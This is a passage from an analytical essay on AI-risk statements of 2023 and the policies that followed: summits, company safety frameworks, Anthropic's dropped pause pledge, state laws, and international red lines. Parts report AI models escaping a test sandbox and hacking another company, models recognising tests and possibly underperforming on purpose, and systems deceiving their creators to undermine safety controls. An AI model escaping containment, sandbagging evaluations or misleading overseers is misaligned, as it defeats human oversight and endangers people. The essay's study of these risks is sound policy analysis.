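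The statement gained this breadth by leaving out nearly everything a government or company would need to act on it. It gives no probability or date, and does not explain how AI might cause extinction or who should prevent it. A signatory could conclude that companies should stop training larger models, that governments should license them, or that a careful company should build the most powerful systems before a careless one does. Altman could therefore sign it without changing any of OpenAI's plans. Fortune (2023) remarked that he had faulted the pause letter for missing technical nuance and then signed a statement with hardly more. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if he judged each text by what it required of him, since vagueness is a problem only when a text requires someone to act.

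The signatures still had some value as testimony, because the heads of three companies had publicly agreed that the technology they were building belonged in the same category as nuclear war. A sceptic could no longer dismiss the idea as one held only by outsiders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had shared the statement within days and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The center had hoped for that kind of attention, but it had not given Sunak a draft rule like the one the scientists at the 1975 conference gave NIH.

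### The distraction objection and a test of it

Many critics thought this attention was going to the wrong problem. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that AI was already causing real harm and that this should come before "end-of-humanity hype". Critics pointed to harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. The pause letter did not persuade Bender, although it raised some of her concerns and its first footnote cited a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of language models.

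Both organisations replied that people could work on more than one danger. The Future of Life Institute pointed to its support for the European Union's AI law and for action against misleading claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety argued that some remedies address more than one danger. If developers were legally liable for the harm their systems caused, for instance, they would have a reason to prevent harms ranging from copyright infringement to assistance with chemical weapons.

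Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) describes three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

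Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. In the third experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

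The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of such a reduction came in the second experiment, where participants who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

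These results are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence against the critics' argument that attention is limited, which is harder to answer. Survey participants could rate every danger highly, but governments have limited budgets and newspapers have limited front-page space. Participants also saw only five headlines, far less exposure than months of news coverage would give them.

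A warning can also raise concern without leading anyone to act. In a preprint, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. If they are right, talk of extinction has less effect on the public than its advocates hope, which may be part of the reason it is less of a distraction than critics fear.

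### Whose interests, and what evidence

Other critics suspected the companies' motives. A commentator on Flux asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why the people who built and profited from AI were leading the warnings about it. One answer was that warning about a hypothetical threat required much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products were already doing. According to Hoes and Gilardi's summary, Hanna and Bender also wrote that the extinction narrative suited technology companies.

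This is a fair criticism of the May statement as evidence about the companies, because signing it required nothing of them. It applies less to Bengio, who signed both texts, or to Hinton, who had given up his job at Google. Meta's leaders did not sign, which suggests that not every large company saw an advantage in the statement. The pause letter is harder to explain as a service to the leading companies, because it would have stopped their largest projects and they rejected it.

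Other critics thought the danger itself was speculative. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that called it "a purely hypothetical risk" derived from thought experiments. The Flux commentator saw no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intent. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the debate over extinction by a superintelligent system "an absurd use of our time".

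The Future of Life Institute admitted that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would arrive, but thought the consequences of being right were too serious to ignore. Advocates often cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The figure shows that the worry was not confined to a fringe, but it summarises researchers' opinions rather than measuring the risk.

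The biologists of 1974 had no demonstrated harm to cite either, but their account of how an accident might happen was specific enough for other scientists to test parts of it. The May 2023 statement gives no such account, so no experiment could confirm or refute it.

### The signatories and critics by 2026

The Future of Life Institute has since asked for more and relied less on the companies' consent. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement's page later showed 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter received. In February 2026, Tegmark argued that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

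Some who had declined to sign in 2023 have moved closer to him. Amodei did not support the pause letter, but he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Meta's chief scientist also signed it, although no leader of the company had signed the extinction statement. *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate halt. Pichai had said in 2023 that no pause could work without government involvement.

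## What governments and developers did after the 2023 statements

In autumn 2023, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission both quoted the whole extinction statement in major speeches and then made proposals. But Britain and the European Union were already working on AI when the statement appeared, so the quotations alone do not prove that the statement changed what they did.

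### Britain's institute and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI, and Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still called its approach "keenly light touch" the day after the statement came out. But Sunak was already discussing extreme risks with AI companies. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before all three publicly signed the statement, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint communiqué, quoted in LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*, listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that on the day of the statement, Sunak cited the meeting as evidence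 that he was working on guardrails. About a week later, his government announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Sunak read out the extinction statement and argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when the technology's biggest developers issue such warnings. He said that companies were testing their own models and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, and said he would propose a global panel of experts at the summit the following week. He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

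The speech is good evidence that the statement influenced how Sunak justified his policy, but weaker evidence that it caused the policy, because he had already met the executives and put £100 million into an AI taskforce before the statement appeared. The statement probably made it easier to spend public money on dangers that many people still considered science fiction, but it did not persuade him to regulate.

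The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no requirements on companies.

Britain's new AI Safety Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, but it depends on access that the companies choose to give. It cannot hold up a release the way NIH held up uncertified plasmids. The United States set up a similar institute in November 2023. Both governments later dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

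### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak's proposal for an expert panel led to the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments asked Yoshua Bengio to chair. He had signed both 2023 statements. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes the second annual edition, published in February 2026, as a 220-page review of the evidence with contributions from 100 experts.

Unlike the one-sentence statement, the report explains how AI might do harm and describes the evidence for each danger. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and lost jobs. It also reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring to the safety institutes. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

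Bengio's report contains no specific policy recommendations, whereas the 1975 conference gave NIH a draft to work from. The report has much more information about the danger than the extinction statement, but ministers still have to decide what to forbid. Bengio said that slow progress on reducing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

This report has a closer documented link to the extinction statement than most later measures do. Sunak proposed the panel in the same speech where he quoted the statement. Six weeks earlier, von der Leyen (2023) had also quoted it in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* and asked for a body on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which was also Sunak's model.

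### Brussels and Washington

Von der Leyen's other main proposal was to finish the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, so the extinction statement could not have prompted it.

The pause letter is more likely to have influenced the AI Act. In April 2023, a few weeks after it appeared, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the law replied with a letter of their own. They found some of the institute's claims alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules designed for it. In June, Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of such models. The reply shows that these members took the pause letter seriously. But lawmakers had been debating these models before the letter appeared, and the success of ChatGPT would have forced them to address the subject anyway.

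In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The Future of Life Institute had not specified such a threshold when it called for a pause in the spring. The order's threshold triggered reporting but did not require companies to stop training.

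The evidence shows only that the October 2023 executive order on AI came after the two 2023 statements, not that they led to it. The order cites neither statement, and the White House had been negotiating with AI companies for months before issuing it. Seven of those companies had accepted voluntary rules by July.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines by withholding grants, but the order had no similar funding behind it, so it no longer bound the companies after the change of administration.

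### How a safety framework works

Developers responded mainly by publishing safety frameworks, which describe tests for dangerous capabilities and what the developer promises to do based on the results. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which the company modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The biosafety levels derive partly from the P1 to P4 scale in the NIH Guidelines, so Anthropic borrowed indirectly from the rules that followed the 1975 conference.

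A model reached one threshold in the 2025 version if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of Anthropic's tests for this, some participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help, others planned with only the internet, and experts compared the plans. Anthropic had to apply its third level of safeguards unless it could rule out that the model had reached the threshold. These included programs that screen questions and answers for weapons-related material, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

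Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The frameworks were a conditional version of the pause the letter had demanded. They tied the halt to a test result, which addressed Sam Altman's complaint that the letter did not explain where a pause was needed. They also specified an action, unlike the 2017 principles and the extinction statement. But each company chose the threshold, ran the test, judged the result and could rewrite the policy.

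### From Seoul to Anthropic's revision

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

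The commitments changed what some companies published. Meta and xAI, neither of which had a framework, released their first versions in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Meta did so even though none of its leaders had signed the extinction statement. Sunak had quoted the statement and hosted the first summit, and Meta made its promise at the second. But no government could punish a company that ignored the deadline. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the same promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai still had no published framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

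Companies also had their own reasons to copy one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. Amodei has reason to think well of his own company's strategy, but this is a plausible account of how frameworks spread without a law.

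The promise to stop was the hardest part to keep. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, which the company replaced with more flexible responses. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

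Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Sundar Pichai had made a similar point about the pause letter. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily at the time of its pledge. A promise to pause matters only when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage, and by 2023 everyone in the industry had to expect competitors.

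In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. He still considered the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and thought it would make later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments.

Anthropic added some commitments in return, including outside review of its risk reports and a public list of dated goals. One goal was to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find ways around its weapons safeguards as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this work in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' findings. Readers can check the date of such a goal, but Anthropic itself judges whether the goal has been met. These goals also differ from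 the old promise because missing one would not stop a model.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular security or safety risk had prompted the delay. The company acted at its own discretion, so a rival or a regulator could not have predicted the decision from the published policy.

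### Nine developers in the 2026 index

The broadest recent comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent nine companies a survey. Seven experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded each area from A to F, choosing their own weights. The institute averaged their grades and kept individual grades confidential.

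| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The institute is an interested party. It wrote the pause letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for that ban. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who helped with the pause letter; David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement; and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

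The institute also counts answering its survey as an indicator, and the five companies that answered took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers good things to report. Either way, the gap between Z.ai, which answered and scored 0.88 out of 4.3, and Alibaba, which did not answer and scored 0.87, is meaningless. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the method did not suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify.

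Findings about what the companies have published are more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the documents. The most important such finding in the index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

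Reviewers also looked at who at each company could stop a release. They found that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes, and that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to its decisions.

### The laws in force by late 2026

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training material and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Bengio helped lead the drafting of a code of practice on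 how to comply.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. These powers are stronger than those NIH had over companies, but four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use them.

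In the United States, the states moved first. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

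- They must publish a safety framework and review it every year.
- Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessments.
- They must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who disclose catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.3 trillion in November 2026.

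SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. The framework must describe how the developer determines that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it will respond. The law does not set the level of danger at which the developer must stop. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore would not prevent another company from dropping a pause pledge, as Anthropic did.

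New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

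### Enforcement in 2026

The US Commerce Department was the first American authority to restrict frontier models in 2026, and it used export-control powers rather than any of these laws. In June, within days of the public release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, it ordered the company to suspend the model on national-security grounds. The Trump administration lifted the restrictions on Anthropic about two weeks later. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its abilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the model's public release followed on 9 July.

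A body with power over developers had therefore acted, and two companies visibly changed what they did. But officials intervened case by case and published no threshold that developers could have used to predict when they would step in. The officials were worried about hacking, and there is no documented link between their actions and any scientists' statement.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when models it was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment, connected to the internet and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered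 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

Press accounts mention claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, both under older and more general law, but not SB 53. The new law may not fit the case well. Its list of critical incidents includes unauthorised access to a model's core data, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. An attack on another company's servers matches at most the last of these.

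The lawsuit shows how a voluntary statement might gain legal weight. Bonta calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also noted the company's own warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks. A company that has warned the public about a danger will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A future plaintiff could use executives' signatures on the extinction statement in the same way, though no court has yet ruled on the argument.

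California also has more to lose than NIH did, because it benefits from the companies' success. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but the state has a strong reason to keep its rules light.

### Who supplied the drafts

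The clearest link between the 2023 statements and American legislation is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill that year. The bill, which Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*, Newsom thought its "stringent" requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies.

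Newsom then asked a group of AI scholars for advice. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, based SB 53 partly on their recommendations on transparency, safety practices and incident reporting. Scientists therefore influenced the law, but mainly as advisers the governor had chosen, a role more like that of the NIH advisory committee than that of people who sign an open letter.

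The other main part of the laws came from the companies. Anthropic had hoped that frameworks like its own would "go on to inform AI laws", and thezvi credits the company with getting the idea into both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The biologists of 1975 also drafted their own rules, but NIH then applied one standard to every laboratory it funded, whereas California lets each company write its own.

In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued that legislation might be needed to keep companies disclosing their safety practices, because their incentives could change as models grew more powerful. The ban failed, and in November 2026 he went further, calling for a federal law with compulsory testing and limits on the speed of AI development. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s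 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that Amodei also opposed a broad federal override of state laws, but thought that even Anthropic's standards were "woefully inadequate".

Some of these measures would probably exist even if nobody had signed a statement in 2023. The EU was already writing its law, and the Commerce Department acted because of what the models could do to computer networks. The extinction statement more likely influenced the Bletchley summit, which Sunak's government announced about a week later. Sunak used the statement to explain why he was acting. Without it, Britain might still have held an AI conference, but perhaps one focused more on investment than on catastrophe. In that case, Meta and xAI would have had no Seoul deadline to meet in February 2025, though California would still have required a framework from any large frontier developer eleven months later.

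## Joint statements by Western and Chinese scientists

In October 2023, shortly before Chinese and American officials signed the Bletchley declaration, 19 scientists and policy experts from China, North America and Europe agreed on a stronger text at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The series has since produced four more consensus statements. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists signed the same demands, which is relevant to the argument by critics of the pause letter that China would carry on while the West stopped.

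### Who convenes, pays and drafts

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Yao and Zhang are senior figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton signed the second, third and fourth statements, but not the first.

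The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, runs the series. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and had become independent by May 2025. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* records another $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy. The forum says it takes no money from AI companies. Local partners have included the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

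Unlike most signatories of the pause letter, the participants help write each statement, at a meeting that lasts a few days. In Beijing they settled the text on the first day. On the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai.

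The first four statements each have only between 19 and a little over 30 signatories, many of whom already worked on AI safety or its governance. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in China or the West generally believe. Few signatories run AI companies. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. No head of a Western frontier developer signed any of the four.

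### Ditchley Park, 2023

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to the press release issued at the time, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The organisers therefore call the meeting IDAIS-Oxford. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the government summit. Some lists date the meeting to 31 October, but that is the date of the press release, which says the event took place "earlier this month".

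The signatories warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. Unlike the one-sentence extinction statement of that May, their text included recommendations for governments, which were to register every model above some level of capability, including copies of models that anyone can download, monitor large data centres, and require outside audits of frontier developers. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

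Their most drastic proposal was to agree on red lines, behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. If developers could not do so, Russell said, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." But the group had not yet decided where the lines should be.

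### The five red lines from Beijing

The second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced five red lines. The table's middle column paraphrases them from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the last column gives a question a regulator would have to settle before applying each one.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the wording leaves open |
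|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance; this includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability | Whether one approval can cover a long series of changes |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Whether to compare it with a search engine, a textbook or an expert's help |
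| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

The red lines are much more specific than the 2017 principles. The first red line also covers more than the principle on recursive self-improvement, because it applies to what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. But it permits self-improvement that people approve and assist, and a company could argue that its automated AI researcher always works under supervision.

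Some of the lines concern a system's abilities, and others concern its actions. The power-seeking line forbids actions, so a regulator could establish a violation only after a system had acted. The replication and cyberattack lines concern ability. A system that could copy itself unaided would cross the replication line even if it never did so. Models that OpenAI was testing showed some of the ability described in the cyberattack line when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether they crossed it depends on how large a loss counts as serious, which the statement does not define.

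As with the pause letter, a developer may not know whether a model crosses a line until after training it. The Beijing signatories recognised this problem and asked for methods of testing models against the lines before there was a real risk of anyone crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer rigorous experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs.

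The scientists also proposed that each country adopt rules meeting a common standard, that international auditors check those rules, and that countries that failed lose access to global markets. No such audits existed yet, so a company could sign without consequences. Zhipu's head, for example, signed in Beijing in March 2024 and its chief scientist signed in Venice that September, but in July 2026 the company, by then called Z.ai, still had not published a safety framework.

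### What a test for replication would need

The replication line concerns copying, which is a more definite event than gaining undue influence. The danger is that a model that escapes its developer's control becomes hard to stop. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that models that were stolen, or that had copied themselves out of a company's computers, could then improve themselves or other systems in dangerous ways.

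To enforce this line, a regulator needs a measurable threshold, someone to do the measuring, and a consequence for failing. NIH had all three for the weakened strains of *E. coli* it certified.

A threshold for an AI model copying itself would have to start with the steps involved. The model needs access to its own weights, the file of numbers that training produces. It also needs enough computing power elsewhere, a way to move the file there and run it, and probably a way to pay for the machines. Testers could build a closed practice environment for each step, but someone must then decide which steps count, what tools the model may use, and how often it must succeed. Whether a model can complete the steps also depends on where it runs and whether its weights are public. A model in a well-guarded data centre may be unable to get at its weights, but if its developer publishes them, it only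 needs to download them.

A model that fails to copy itself in every test may still be able to do so. If it has a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester who sees 100 failures in 100 attempts can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 failures in a row. A popular model may run more often than that in a day, so a success rate that seems negligible in the laboratory may matter in use.

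The calculation also assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform, even if it recognises the test. Biologists did not have this problem, because bacteria cannot deliberately underperform. A developer testing its own product has a further reason to be satisfied too soon, since a failed test could prevent a release. An outside evaluator would have less reason to be lenient, but would need access to the model, its settings and enough computing power to run thousands of trials.

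The last requirement is an enforceable consequence. Shutting down all copies, as the Oxford signatories proposed, might work for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but it cannot work for one that thousands of people have downloaded. For such models, the test would have to come before release, and an official would need the power to forbid the release.

### Enforcement as planned in Venice

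IT-Online reported that participants in the third dialogue, in September 2024, worked on concrete proposals to keep developers from crossing the Beijing red lines. The dialogue produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which has three parts.

The part on emergency preparedness is addressed to governments. Dangerous systems might arrive sooner than expected, so states should agree in advance on what to do, whatever they think of the timetable. A new international body would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including a model register and a set of "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a response agreed beforehand. As in the Beijing plan, countries that did not comply could lose access to markets.

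The safety assurance part comes closest to a working test. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model might be close to a red line. For replication, the threshold might be the ability to complete most of the steps with some help. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the chance of harm is low. Engineers already prepare safety cases for other dangerous technologies. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

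In principle, this proposal meets all the requirements for a test. The warning threshold replaces a vague limit with a level that testers can measure, outsiders judge the evidence, and a developer without approval has to stop. The proposal also resembles NIH's review of experiments. But the signatories did not set a numerical value for any threshold, and their reviewers, unlike NIH's, would have authority only if a legislature granted it.

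The third part calls for research on verification, which would help countries trust each other's commitments. If the United States and China both promised to forbid self-replicating systems, each would want to check that the other was complying, without letting inspectors read its own companies' secrets. The signatories proposed research on outside audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, which they hoped would eventually let one state check another's claims about its largest training runs. In 2023, the group had asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Venice statement set a looser target, that independent funds should "eventually" reach a third of AI research and development spending.

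The Venice statement was the group's third joint statement, although Gardels called it the first consensus of its kind between scientists from East and West. It was the most detailed of the first three and the only one with a procedure that a ministry could have turned into a draft law.

### Deception in Shanghai

The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt mainly with the fifth red line, deception. In the statement, reproduced in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the other signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", and supported this with examples and case studies. Sixteen months earlier, the dialogue in Beijing had treated deception only as something to prevent.

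If they were right, the problem extends beyond the deception line to the other four, because a model that can mislead its examiners about replication or weapons may pass every test. Deception is also hard to test for separately. To learn whether a model is hiding an ability, an examiner has to find out by some other means whether the model has it.

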